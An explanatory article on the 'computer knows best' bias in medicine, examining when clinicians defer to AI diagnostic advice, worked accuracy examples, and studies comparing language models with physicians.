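# The "Computer Knows Best" Bias in Medicine and Its Effect on Clinical Dialogue and Second Opinions

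## What deference to an algorithm means in clinical work

In medicine, deference to an algorithm means that a clinician adopts a computer system's answer in place of her own because it came from the computer. Hospitals use software that reads scans, scores risks and answers clinical questions, and many people believe, sometimes correctly, that it outperforms doctors. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) starts from a simple case in which the treating physician judges a patient's CT scan normal, but an AI system that processed the same images has flagged an abnormality.

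When a physician finds no abnormality in a patient's images and the software reports one, one of them is wrong. The physician can keep her reading, change it, or ask a colleague for a second opinion, which is a further assessment of the same case, ideally made without knowing the first. If she changes it, she may have gone back to the images and found a small shadow she had missed. In that case the software drew her attention to evidence, and the new reading is as much hers as the old one was. Or she may have looked again, still found nothing, and reported the abnormality anyway because the software has a better record than she does. She has deferred only in this second case, although the patient's file would look the same in both.

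### Where the advice enters a decision

Algorithmic advice is any diagnosis, score, alert or recommendation that a computer system gives a clinician. Older instruments, such as laboratory analysers, supply a number like a potassium level, and the clinician works out what it means. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that AI systems supply the interpretation itself. A doctor who accepts "probable sepsis" from such a system has therefore adopted its conclusion.

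Image-reading software gives advice while the doctor is looking at the image. In colonoscopy, for example, detection software marks possible polyps on the live video as the doctor moves the scope. She may never form a fully independent first impression, because a mark can appear before she has finished looking.

Risk alerts appear without anyone requesting them. A sepsis model, for example, runs in the background on data from the patient's record and produces a warning when the estimated risk passes a threshold. These warnings affect which patients a doctor thinks about, and doctors can mistake the absence of a warning for evidence that a patient is safe. Prescribing alerts come later, when the doctor has chosen a drug and is about to order it.

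Clinicians can use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, while the diagnosis or treatment is still undecided. The clinician describes the case in ordinary prose and receives a list of possible diagnoses or a plan, often with reasons. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, an article of October 2026, warns that a fluent, coherent recommendation reduces the effort a reader puts into finding another interpretation, and that good prose can hide how uncertain the answer is.

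AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on the quality of health care, says that clinicians who use AI often go from making decisions to reviewing the AI's output. They become the last check on a flagged lung cancer, a sepsis warning or a drafted message to a patient. This arrangement depends on people reviewing effectively and consistently, and the agency warns that they often don't.

### From "doctor knows best" to "computer knows best"

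For much of the twentieth century, doctors chose the treatment and patients went along, on the assumption that the doctor knows best. Bioethicists argued against this paternalism for decades, and the ideal that replaced it is shared decision-making, in which the doctor contributes medical knowledge and the patient's values help determine which treatment is best for that patient.

Rosalind McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?* in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, warned that software could undermine shared decision-making between doctors and patients. Her example was Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that oncologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had helped to train. It used a cancer patient's clinical details to produce a ranked list of treatments, coloured green, amber or red. The ranking was based on survival statistics, which built in the value judgement that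 longer life is better. Some patients with a terminal illness would rather have comfort than another round of chemotherapy. They could still say so after the list appeared, but McDougall thought that was too late, because the patient's values should determine the ranking. She asked for "value-flexible" systems that rank the options by what the individual patient cares about.

One can object that a ranked list is only advice and leaves the decision with doctor and patient. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci took up the argument with McDougall in the same journal, and Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, returned to their exchange. The objection is fair, but its strength depends on whether clinicians treat the list as advice.

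In a passage that appears in MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence is infiltrating health care*, Melissa McCradden and Roxanne Kirsch of the Hospital for Sick Children in Ontario write that paternalism can return when people rank AI above all other evidence, so that an "all-knowing AI" replaces the all-knowing doctor. A 2023 article, *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence*, uses McDougall's phrase "computer knows best" and warns that AI may weaken clinicians' authority and independent judgement. Hofmann (2026), in *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism*, attributes part of the problem to the authority people perceive in such systems.

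So the phrase has come to cover two separate worries. McDougall's would remain even if the software never made a factual mistake, because a flawless survival estimate doesn't determine how much survival matters to the patient. The worry about clinicians' judgement is that the software is sometimes wrong, and a doctor who has stopped relying on her own reading will not notice. Only this second worry applies to a question like the CT scan, because the patient's preferences don't affect whether the abnormality exists.

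### Going along without thinking, and choosing to go along

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice and discount contrary information. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the usual definition from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition includes both commission errors (acting on wrong advice) and omission errors (missing a problem because the system did not flag it).

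In electronic prescribing, a doctor makes a commission error by dropping a suitable drug because of a false alert, and an omission error by letting a dangerous combination through because no alert appeared. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment that found both kinds of error. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease consultation, predicts that chatbots will lead to both as well. One possible commission error it describes is starting HIV treatment too early in a patient who also has a cryptococcal infection.

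Omission errors are harder to catch because no disagreement between the physician and the software prompts anyone to stop and check. If the software had marked the CT scan as normal, a physician who would otherwise have found a nodule might have spent less time looking and missed it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) describes automation bias as accepting the software's guidance and no longer searching for confirming evidence, and notes that the effect is reportedly strongest when the software's result is "normal". The article distinguishes this from automation complacency, which is poor monitoring of a system that has usually been reliable, especially by people who are handling several tasks at once or are at the end of a shift.

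The opposite mistake is under-reliance, which means rejecting correct algorithmic advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, lists among its causes confidence in one's own ability and a fixed belief that the advice is inferior. The review also distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. A doctor may distrust a system and still have to rely on it.

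Anchoring occurs when the first opinion a person sees influences their later ones. For example, a physician who would have put a patient's risk at 30 per cent on her own might settle on 60 after seeing an algorithm's score of 80. She hasn't adopted the algorithm's answer, and she may think that 60 is her independent estimate. That makes anchoring harder for her to notice than deference, which she can report if someone asks.

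A physician can also defer thoughtfully, after comparing her own record with the system's. Pozzi and colleagues discuss several philosophers who defend deferring. Grote and Berens consider a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify the same skin lesion differently, each with similar confidence. They think deferring seems reasonable if several expert clinicians' opinions went into training and validating the algorithm. Bjerring and Busch argue that when the system really is superior, a practitioner who meets her obligations as a knower will align her verdict with it, though they worry that this will damage patient-centred medicine.

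From outside, a clinician who defers deliberately may be hard to tell from a colleague who just clicks "accept". On the account of authority that Pozzi and colleagues take from the philosopher Arnon Keren, an authority's word gives us a reason to disregard the other evidence we have, so even well-reasoned deference can end the search for evidence, much as automation bias does. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* describes a junior doctor who sees a patient with chest pain in a busy emergency department. She takes the history, examines the patient, orders an ECG and blood tests, and then consults the department's AI system because the guideline calls for it. If she adopts its diagnosis, one way to find out whether she has reasoned or given in is to ask what would change her mind. If she is deferring deliberately, she should stop when she learns that the system does badly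 on patients like this one, whereas a doctor with automation bias probably wouldn't have asked how well it does on them.

Pozzi and colleagues think that defenders of deference are too quick to treat a system as an expert because it performs well. A clinician often has information that the software lacks, such as what the patient has told her, and she and the software tend to make different errors. There is therefore reason to expect that she will sometimes be right when she disagrees with a system that performs better overall.

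### Four hundred cases

An invented example shows how important those disagreements are. A clinician and an algorithm each answer yes or no to whether a scan shows an abnormality, in 400 cases. Alone, the clinician is right in 300 (75 per cent) and the algorithm in 360 (90 per cent). If their errors are independent, so that a case that misleads one is no more likely than any other to mislead the other, both are right in 0.75 × 0.90 × 400 = 270 cases. Only the algorithm is right in 90, only the clinician in 30, and both are wrong in 10.

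The clinician and the algorithm disagree in 120 cases, and deferring affects her accuracy only in those. If she always defers, her accuracy rises from 75 to 90 per cent, but she gets 30 cases wrong that she would have got right on her own. If she never defers, she gets those 30 right but misses the 90 that the algorithm would have corrected. If she could choose correctly in every disagreement, she would get 390 out of 400 cases right, or 97.5 per cent. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses a benchmark of this general kind, the best result achievable by combining human and AI predictions, and compares it with the result of using either one alone.

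Even if the clinician always chose the right answer when either they or the algorithm had it, the 10 cases in which both are wrong would remain. Two wrong answers to a yes/no question are the same, so the clinician and the algorithm agree in these cases. This is false confirmation, and nothing about the case prompts anyone to look again. AHRQ notes that clinicians may scrutinise an output less when it matches what they already suspect.

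Judgement retained is the share of cases a clinician still gets right after seeing wrong advice, out of those she had right beforehand. In the example, it is the share of the 30 that she still gets right. This measure is needed because accuracy alone does not show what has happened to the clinician's own judgement.

| How the clinician handles disagreement | Correct advice accepted | Judgement retained | Final accuracy |
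|---|---|---|---|
| Never defers | 0 of 90 | 30 of 30 (100%) | 75% |
| Always defers | 90 of 90 | 0 of 30 (0%) | 90% |
| Defers selectively, with some mistakes | 72 of 90 | 18 of 30 (60%) | 90% |
| Chooses correctly every time | 90 of 90 | 30 of 30 (100%) | 97.5% |

Going from never deferring to always deferring raises accuracy by 15 points while judgement retained falls from 100 per cent to zero. And the clinician who defers selectively has exactly the same accuracy as the one who always defers, although she keeps 18 correct judgements that the other loses. The general relation is

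accuracy = (270 + 90a + 30r) / 400,

where *a* is the share of correct advice that she accepts and *r* is judgement retained. Rejecting good advice is costly here because there is three times as much of it to reject. If she wrongly turns down 9 of the 90 correct answers, she has to keep more than 9 of her own 30 to beat plain deference. If she turns down more than 30, she can't beat it at all. A clinician with no idea which disagreements she is winning would therefore be more accurate if she gave up and always deferred. Raees and Papangelis would still not call that appropriate reliance, because on the definition they adopt a person must be able to discriminate between correct and incorrect advice and act on the difference. Someone who accepts everything from an accurate system is merely complying.

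Researchers on human-AI decisions already have a measure nearly the same as judgement retained, called relative self-reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the cases in which a person and an AI system first disagree by who was right and whether the person switched. When the person was right and the advice was wrong, holding firm is "correct self-reliance" and switching is over-reliance. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines relative self-reliance as the number of correct self-reliance cases divided by the total of correct self-reliance and over-reliance cases, which for yes/no questions is the same as judgement retained.

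The measured rate of deference depends heavily on the choice of denominator. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, an article on software for planning cancer treatment, cites a study in which clinicians gave up their own correct decisions for erroneous computer advice in 6 per cent of cases. In the example, the clinician who always defers gives up a correct decision for erroneous advice in 30 of 400 cases, or 7.5 per cent. A share of all cases can stay low even when a clinician always defers, because the algorithm is seldom wrong when the clinician is right.

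The example is simpler than hospital practice. Cases that are hard for a doctor are often hard for software too. If both were wrong in 30 cases instead of 10, with their individual accuracies unchanged, the clinician alone would be right in only 10 cases, and the ceiling on accuracy would be 92.5 per cent. Treatment decisions may not have a single right answer to count. Measuring judgement retained also requires a record of what the clinician thought before she saw the advice. An experiment can collect this, but an ordinary hospital file often lacks it, particularly when the software's mark was already on the image when she opened it.

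## Whether algorithms outperform clinicians, and what that says about a single disagreement

The 400-case example assumed that the algorithm was right more often than the clinician. For some kinds of prediction, evidence of this goes back to the 1950s. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed some twenty studies that compared experts' forecasts, such as which prisoners would break parole, with those of a simple statistical rule. In nearly all of them, the rule did about as well as the experts or better. Meehl also described an exception, in which a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Meehl expected such cases to be rare.

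Those rules needed a person to collect a few facts and enter them. A language model can work from the notes in a patient's record, so researchers can now compare it with doctors on the whole task of proposing a diagnosis.

### What recent comparisons found

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 series of models in six experiments, published in *Science* in April 2026 as *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*. Most of the physicians' scores came from earlier studies that had used the same cases. One experiment used 143 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The correct diagnosis was on the model's list of possibilities in 78 per cent of them, and first on the list in 52 per cent. In another experiment, which asked for the probability of a disease before and after a test, the model did about as well as the older GPT-4,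 while the estimates of 553 clinicians varied much more widely. The table gives the main comparisons from the other four. Attending physicians are fully qualified specialists, and residents are doctors still in specialist training.

| Task | Model | Physicians | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing up the reasoning in 20 teaching cases, at four stages each | full marks in 78 of 80 | attendings 28 of 80, residents 16 of 72 | yes |
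| Listing the diagnoses a doctor must not miss, in 18 of those cases | median 92% | similar | no |
| Choosing the next steps in management, 5 cases | median 89% | 34% with usual references, 41% with GPT-4 | yes |
| Reasoning towards a diagnosis, 6 cases | median 97% | 74% with usual references, 76% with GPT-4 | no |
| Listing the right diagnosis at triage, 76 emergency patients | 67% | 55% and 50% | yes |
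| Listing it at admission, same patients | 82% | 79% and 70% | no |

The emergency cases are the closest to ordinary practice. Brodeur and colleagues selected the patients at random from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. o1 and two attending physicians in internal medicine each listed up to five diagnoses from the text in the record at triage, after the emergency doctor's first assessment, and at admission. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing which came from a machine, and when asked to guess, they mostly said they couldn't tell. The model led the two physicians by 12 and 17 percentage points at triage, when the record contained the least information. By admission, its lead had shrunk to 3 and 12 points.

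The paper's claim in its abstract that the model outperformed physicians in all experiments is stronger than the results allow. On the six diagnostic cases, the model scored 20 points higher than physicians using their usual references, but with so few cases the confidence interval ran from just below zero to 41. It had no significant lead on the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, where errors do the most harm. The largest gap was 55 points, on the management cases. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a published letter by allenlimd, argues that this gap cannot be cleanly attributed to the model's superiority. One possible reason is that a marking scheme with points for each item named rewards long answers.

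Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The model saw only text, whereas a doctor also sees scans and notices how distressed a patient is. The cases came from internal and emergency medicine. The experiments tested the model alone, so they don't measure how well a doctor would do with it. The researchers call the emergency experiment a proof of concept because emergency department decisions are mostly about who needs treatment first and where the patient should go next, and less about naming the disease.

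Public statements about the study were bolder. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) quotes co-author Adam Rodman as saying, "It works for making diagnoses in the real world." An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), claimed "superhuman" performance in every experiment. The *Science* version drops the word, although most of the figures are nearly the same. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objects to the press release's claim that the model had outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions. The model had listed possible diagnoses but had not managed any patients.

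Drogt and colleagues (2024), in guidance on how to report claims that AI outperforms doctors, complain that such claims are often unspecific and lack context. A specific version of the emergency result would be that o1, given the text available at triage, listed the right diagnosis or a very close one for 67 per cent of 76 patients at one Boston hospital, compared with 55 and 50 per cent for two internists. With these details, a doctor elsewhere could see how far her own patients and task differ from those in the study.

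### When the doctor has the model too

An earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), tested whether giving physicians a model improves their diagnostic reasoning. It randomly assigned 50 physicians to work with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use ordinary references and had an hour for up to six written cases. Graders who didn't know which physicians had used GPT-4 scored the diagnoses each physician considered, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone, using a prompt the researchers had refined, scored 92 per cent.

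This last figure comes from a secondary analysis of three runs on six cases. GPT-4 led the physicians who worked without it by 16 points, with a confidence interval of 2 to 30 points. Brodeur and colleagues then used the same six cases and the same physicians' scores for their own diagnostic comparison, so the two papers are not independent evidence on that point.

Physicians who had copied answers as good as GPT-4's would have scored far above 76 per cent. Either their own prompts produced worse answers or they failed to use good ones, which would be under-reliance. On the management cases, however, physicians with GPT-4 scored 41 per cent and GPT-4 alone scored 42. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, also writing for the Science Media Centre, takes this as a sign that doctors may unconsciously defer to the AI. The scores are consistent with that, but two groups can have the same average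 while giving different answers. Testing for deference would require comparing the answers case by case, with a record of what the physicians thought before they consulted GPT-4.

If a system is more accurate than the person using it, the person can improve by always following it. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that it is then unclear why a human should take part in the decision, apart from ethical and legal reasons. According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in *JAMA* argues that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it also outperforms the two together, so physicians who step in to correct its errors will probably make the results worse. One reason, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), is that clinicians sometimes misjudge when to trust a model.

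*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* seems to contradict this, because adding one physician's diagnoses improved the results of every language model tested, although the average physician was less accurate than most of the models. But the researchers merged the physician's list with the model's and did not ask her to decide whether the model was right. Merging favoured correct diagnoses because physicians and models made different mistakes, while their correct answers coincided. A physician's independent opinion can therefore be worth having even if she is bad at deciding when to overrule the model. *From Tool to Teammate*, a later trial of ways to combine physicians and AI, treats the design of their interaction as a separate problem.

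### From a better record to a duty to defer

Philosophers have turned this kind of evidence into an argument that clinicians should defer. Bjerring and Busch (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, give a version that we can set out as follows:

1. In some area of medicine, the AI system is more accurate, more reliable and better informed than the practitioner.
2. The practitioner knows this.
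3. Someone who knows of such a source should treat it as an expert and align her verdicts with it.
4. Nothing else overrides this obligation.

So when the system contradicts her, she should adopt its verdict.

Bjerring and Busch are writing about future systems, and they assume for the sake of argument that these outperform clinicians. They warn readers to treat early reports of AI's reliability cautiously. One study they cite compared a deep-learning system with specialists at reading retinal scans. The system's error rate was 5.5 per cent, against 6.7 and 6.8 per cent for the two best specialists. The difference was much smaller when the specialists could also use the patient's history and clinical notes, as they normally would. Bjerring and Busch reply that future systems will have more information than even an expert does. That may be right, but a clinician today has to work with the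 system on her ward and the data it actually receives.

She also has to know how good the system is. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Trust the AI?*, asked 37 physicians to rate language models' and other physicians' analyses of nine clinical cases. Models that scored higher on standard medical tests also seemed more capable to the physicians, but among the strongest models a better score made less difference to that impression. Such impressions are a rough guide to a system's average accuracy, and an even rougher one to its accuracy on a particular kind of patient.

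The obligation to treat the system as an expert rests on an analogy with a general practitioner who is unsure how to read an MR image and should adopt the opinion of a specialist who has inspected it. This is sensible when the specialist has all the practitioner's relevant evidence and more skill in using it. But if the practitioner knows that the patient once had an operation exactly where the shadow appears, and the specialist doesn't, she should tell the specialist before accepting the opinion. She can't do this with a system that takes only images, and she can't infer from its past record what it would have concluded with that information. Meehl's broken leg example raises the same problem. Bjerring and Busch acknowledge that many of the best systems don't explain their judgements, which makes it even harder for her to find out whether the old operation would have mattered.

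Grote and Berens describe a dermatologist who disagrees with an algorithm about a skin lesion. Their argument doesn't require the algorithm to be superior, and Pozzi and colleagues read them as treating human experts and AI systems as comparable authorities. Grote and Berens's case for deferring rests on the panel of experts whose opinions were used to train the algorithm. A panel often does better than one of its members, so there is some reason to expect the algorithm to perform well. But it can inherit mistakes that the experts share. It may also do badly on a lesion unlike any they classified, and the dermatologist examining the patient may be able to see that the lesion is unusual.

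Finally, other considerations may override the duty to follow the better source. Bjerring and Busch mention practical know-how that nobody can encode in software, and a patient's possible right to refuse AI-assisted diagnosis. Their main conclusion is that a doctor who honours this duty will violate the ideals of patient-centred medicine. Those ideals require doctor and patient to share information and deliberate together, and a doctor who adopts a verdict she can't explain has little to share. Bjerring and Busch leave this conflict unresolved, and they don't conclude that clinicians should, all things considered, defer.

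### The chance that the algorithm is right

Even if we grant the system's superiority on average, we still need to know how likely it is to be right when a clinician disagrees with it. For a question with only two possible answers, such as whether a scan is abnormal, exactly one of them is right in each disagreement. Let *a* now stand for the algorithm's accuracy and *c* for the clinician's. If their errors are independent, the algorithm alone is right in a share *a*(1 − *c*) of all cases, and the clinician alone in a share *c*(1 − *a*). The chance that the algorithm is right, given that they disagree, is

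*a*(1 − *c*) / [*a*(1 − *c*) + *c*(1 − *a*)].

In the 400-case example, *a* is 0.90 and *c* is 0.75, so the algorithm is right in 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.075), or 75 per cent, of disagreements (90 out of 120). Telling a clinician who disagrees with the algorithm that "it's right nine times out of ten" therefore gives her the wrong number. Her own reading is also evidence, and her disagreement lowers the chance that the algorithm is right from 90 to 75 per cent.

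The same thing happens in real data. Brodeur and colleagues compared o1-preview with GPT-4 on 70 of the journal puzzles. The models did equally well on 48, o1-preview did better on 17, and GPT-4 did better on 5. GPT-4 was clearly worse on average, but it still had the better answer in 5 of the 22 cases where the two differed, or 23 per cent.

The formula gives a very different result for patients on whom the algorithm is weak. Suppose its accuracy falls to 60 per cent for one group, say people with scars from earlier surgery, while the clinician's stays at 75 per cent. The chance that the algorithm is right in a disagreement is then 0.15 / 0.45, or 33 per cent. Its overall accuracy can still be 90 per cent if, for example, 40 of the 400 patients are in this group and it is right about 336 of the other 360.

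| Patients | Disagreements | Algorithm right | Clinician right | Chance that the algorithm is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 120 | 90 | 30 | 75% |
| The 360 without scars | 102 | 84 | 18 | 82% |
| The 40 with scars | 18 | 6 | 12 | 33% |

If the clinician always defers, she gets 360 cases right. If she defers except when the patient has scars, she loses 6 of the algorithm's correct answers but gains 12 of her own, for a total of 366. To do this, she needs only a breakdown of the algorithm's accuracy by type of patient, not special insight into individual scans. Xing also criticizes the emergency experiment for lacking such a breakdown. Without one, nobody can tell whether the model's errors are concentrated among, for instance, elderly patients or people who don't speak English.

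The formula assumes, among other things, that the errors are independent. With 30 shared errors instead of 10, the algorithm would be right in 70 of 80 disagreements, or 87.5 per cent. Its share rises mainly because there are fewer cases in which the clinician is right and the algorithm is wrong, 10 instead of 30. When a question has only two possible answers, the party that is more accurate on that kind of case will be right in more of the disagreements, however the errors overlap.

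The formula also averages over two kinds of disagreement that a clinician can easily tell apart. In the CT case, the software reports an abnormality and the physician doesn't. Suppose that only 1 scan in 20 is abnormal, and that each party is equally accurate on normal and abnormal scans, the software at 90 per cent and the physician at 75. Among 4,000 scans, the software will flag 330 that the physician calls normal, and it will be right about only 45 of them, or about 14 per cent. The physician will flag 870 that the software calls normal, and the software will be right about 855 of those, or about 98 per cent. The average over all 1,200 disagreements is still 75 per cent.

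A physician who knew this would still have reason to look again at a flagged scan. A 14 per cent chance of a missed cancer may well justify another test, even though she is probably right that the scan is normal. The harm each possible mistake would do affects what she should do about the disagreement, but not how likely the algorithm is to be right.

Many clinical questions have more than two possible answers, so both parties to a disagreement may be wrong, as Pozzi and colleagues stress. The triage figures from Boston allow a rough estimate of how often this happens. The model scored 67.1 per cent and the better of the two physicians 55.3 per cent. If each list counts as a single answer, errors are independent, and two wrong answers always differ, the model alone would be right in 48 per cent of disagreements, the physician alone in 29 per cent, and neither in 23 per cent. The model would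 be more likely to be right than the physician, but it would still be wrong in slightly more than half of their disagreements.

To use any of this, a clinician would need to know how accurate the algorithm is on patients like this one and how accurate she is on the same kind of case, which again takes a record of her unaided readings. She would also need some idea of how far their errors overlap and how common the condition is. *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* suggests a less formal method, in which physicians treat AI like a colleague with slightly different expertise and consider both its past record relative to theirs and its confidence in the case at hand. The physicians in that study mostly followed the AI's opinion when it was correct and followed it much less often when it was wrong, so at least some clinicians can do better than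 a fixed rule. The method requires the system's stated confidence to be reliable.

### Four zones

A hospital could decide in advance, task by task, how to divide work between clinicians and AI. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) propose a framework for this in *NEJM AI*, with four zones: human-dominant, AI-dominant, hybrid review and disagreement resolution. A task's zone depends on how accurate the clinician and the AI are relative to each other, and on how often each is right where the other is wrong.

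Accuracy alone would not be enough, because the value of a clinician's review also depends on whether she is wrong in the same cases as the algorithm. Suppose the algorithm is still 90 per cent accurate and the clinician 75 per cent, but she is also wrong in all 40 cases that the algorithm gets wrong. She then has no correct answers to add, and she makes the result worse whenever she overrules the algorithm. This would be a good candidate for the AI-dominant zone. If their accuracies were the same but their errors were independent, she would be right in 30 of those 40 cases, and it might be worth paying for a review that can find some of them.

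Now suppose that both are right in 80 per cent of cases and that their errors are independent. They disagree in 128 of 400 cases, and each is right in 64 of those, so the formula gives 50 per cent. Always following either one, or tossing a coin when they disagree, gives 80 per cent accuracy, whereas settling every disagreement correctly would give 96 per cent. The case for spending time on resolving disagreements is strongest here, because disagreements are common and neither party's record justifies following it by default.

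Under Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement, every conflict between an AI diagnosis and the physician in charge goes to a second physician, regardless of the AI's and the first physician's track records. Pozzi and colleagues criticise the rule for neglecting the details of the case. With zones, a hospital could reserve the second physician for the tasks where she is most likely to help. It would have to draw the zones narrowly, because it can be right to defer to an algorithm for most patients but not for those with scars, and in Boston the model's lead over the better physician nearly disappeared between triage and admission. A zone could also become outdated when the hospital updates the software or begins to see different patients.

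## How a clinician's own judgement gives way to the algorithm's advice

In the 400-case example, a clinician who always deferred lost 30 correct answers, and she could have kept them only by recognising when she was right and the algorithm was wrong. Experiments can test whether clinicians recognise such cases, because researchers decide in advance which advice will be wrong. The usual benchmark is a 2023 mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions presented as an AI system's. Inexperienced readers were right 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

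The inexperienced readers probably gave up fewer than 60 correct judgements in every hundred. Correct suggestions prevent some mistakes, which raises the readers' accuracy on those mammograms, and some readers would have misread the mammograms with incorrect suggestions even without any advice. To separate these effects, we need unaided answers from these clinicians or similar ones.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant followed each conversation and suggested diagnoses, which the doctor could see in only some of the consultations. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8 per cent of the time if she could see it and 38.8 per cent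 if she couldn't. The 17-point difference is the estimated effect of seeing the suggestion, but with so few consultations it could be due to chance (P = 0.09). About 70 per cent of the matching errors made with visible advice would probably have happened without it. Overall, the assistant seemed to help. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and these included the right one in 74.6 per cent of consultations with visible advice and 62.3 per cent without.

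### Starting from someone else's answer

A clinician who sees advice before making up her mind can use it as the starting point for her own reading. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a short history and a proposed diagnosis. Some participants believed the diagnosis came from an AI system, and others believed it came from a radiologist. For each participant, the proposed diagnosis was wrong in two randomly chosen cases. Among the radiologists, 28 per cent gave a wrong diagnosis in both of these cases, and another 28 per cent got both right. Among the other physicians, 42 per cent got both wrong and 17 per cent got both right. Some of the physicians who got both wrong had high scores overall.

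Gaube and colleagues suggest that the proposed diagnosis anchored the participants, who then looked for features that fitted it. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't record where the participants looked and had no group that read the X-rays without advice.

Anchoring is easier to see when the answer is a number, because a clinician can move part of the way towards the advice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward, with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients with sepsis, the physician chose doses of fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw doses said to come from an AI system and chose again. The researchers had made up the recommendations, and two of the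 six were unsafe because they were far too high or too low.

Physicians changed at least one dose in 46 per cent of trials. The average change in the vasopressor dose was 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after an unsafe recommendation and 0.01 after a safe one. Festor and colleagues also measured each change as a fraction of the gap between the physician's first dose and the recommended one, and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice. Yet in most of the unsafe trials, the physicians said they would stop a machine from giving the recommended dose. It seems that a physician can judge a recommendation dangerous and still change their own dose after seeing it. The averages don't prove that any individual did this, however, and the physicians who changed their doses most after unsafe advice tended to be the ones who asked for senior help.

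A clinician can also be too anchored to her own first answer to benefit from good advice. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) found little sign of this in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*. Fifty physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain and answered four questions, and could revise each answer after seeing GPT-4's advice. Average scores rose from 47 to 65 per cent among those who saw a white man play the patient, and from 63 to 80 per cent among those who saw a Black woman. Before the advice, only 12 per cent had chosen the correct answer, which was to give a full dose of aspirin and refer the patient to the emergency department. These physicians improved by deferring to the algorithm, but the experiment covered a single case and included no deliberately wrong advice, so it can't show whether they would have resisted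 bad advice.

### Evidence that nobody collects

A clinician who accepts an answer early may stop gathering the evidence that would have corrected it. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with an invented disease and drug. Physicians treated 60 fictitious patients one at a time and learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered. Each patient had a meaningless label, presented as an AI system's classification, with half labelled highly sensitive to the drug and half barely sensitive.

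In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70 per cent of patients recovered if they got the drug and 20 per cent if they didn't, whether or not they were labelled "highly sensitive" to it. The physicians gave the drug to 89 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 per cent of the others. Afterwards they rated how well it worked for each group on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but they gave 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others. In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without the drug. The correct rating was therefore zero for both groups, but the physicians gave 67.6 and 47.2.

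The labels influenced what evidence the physicians saw. To discover that the drug was useless, a physician had to compare treated patients with untreated ones. But in the second experiment, physicians left an average of only 6 or 7 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated. About 16 of the 23 or so treated patients recovered, and each recovery seemed to confirm that the drug worked and the label was right.

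This can't be the whole explanation, because the average physician left about 19 of the 30 "barely sensitive" patients untreated and could see about 13 of them recover, yet still rated the drug at 47 for that group. People tend to credit a treatment when recoveries are common, and physicians did so here despite having evidence to the contrary.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and doctors learn to work within established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This is a fair defence of their treatment decisions, but a weaker one of their ratings of how well the drug had worked, because they had just seen the patients' outcomes.

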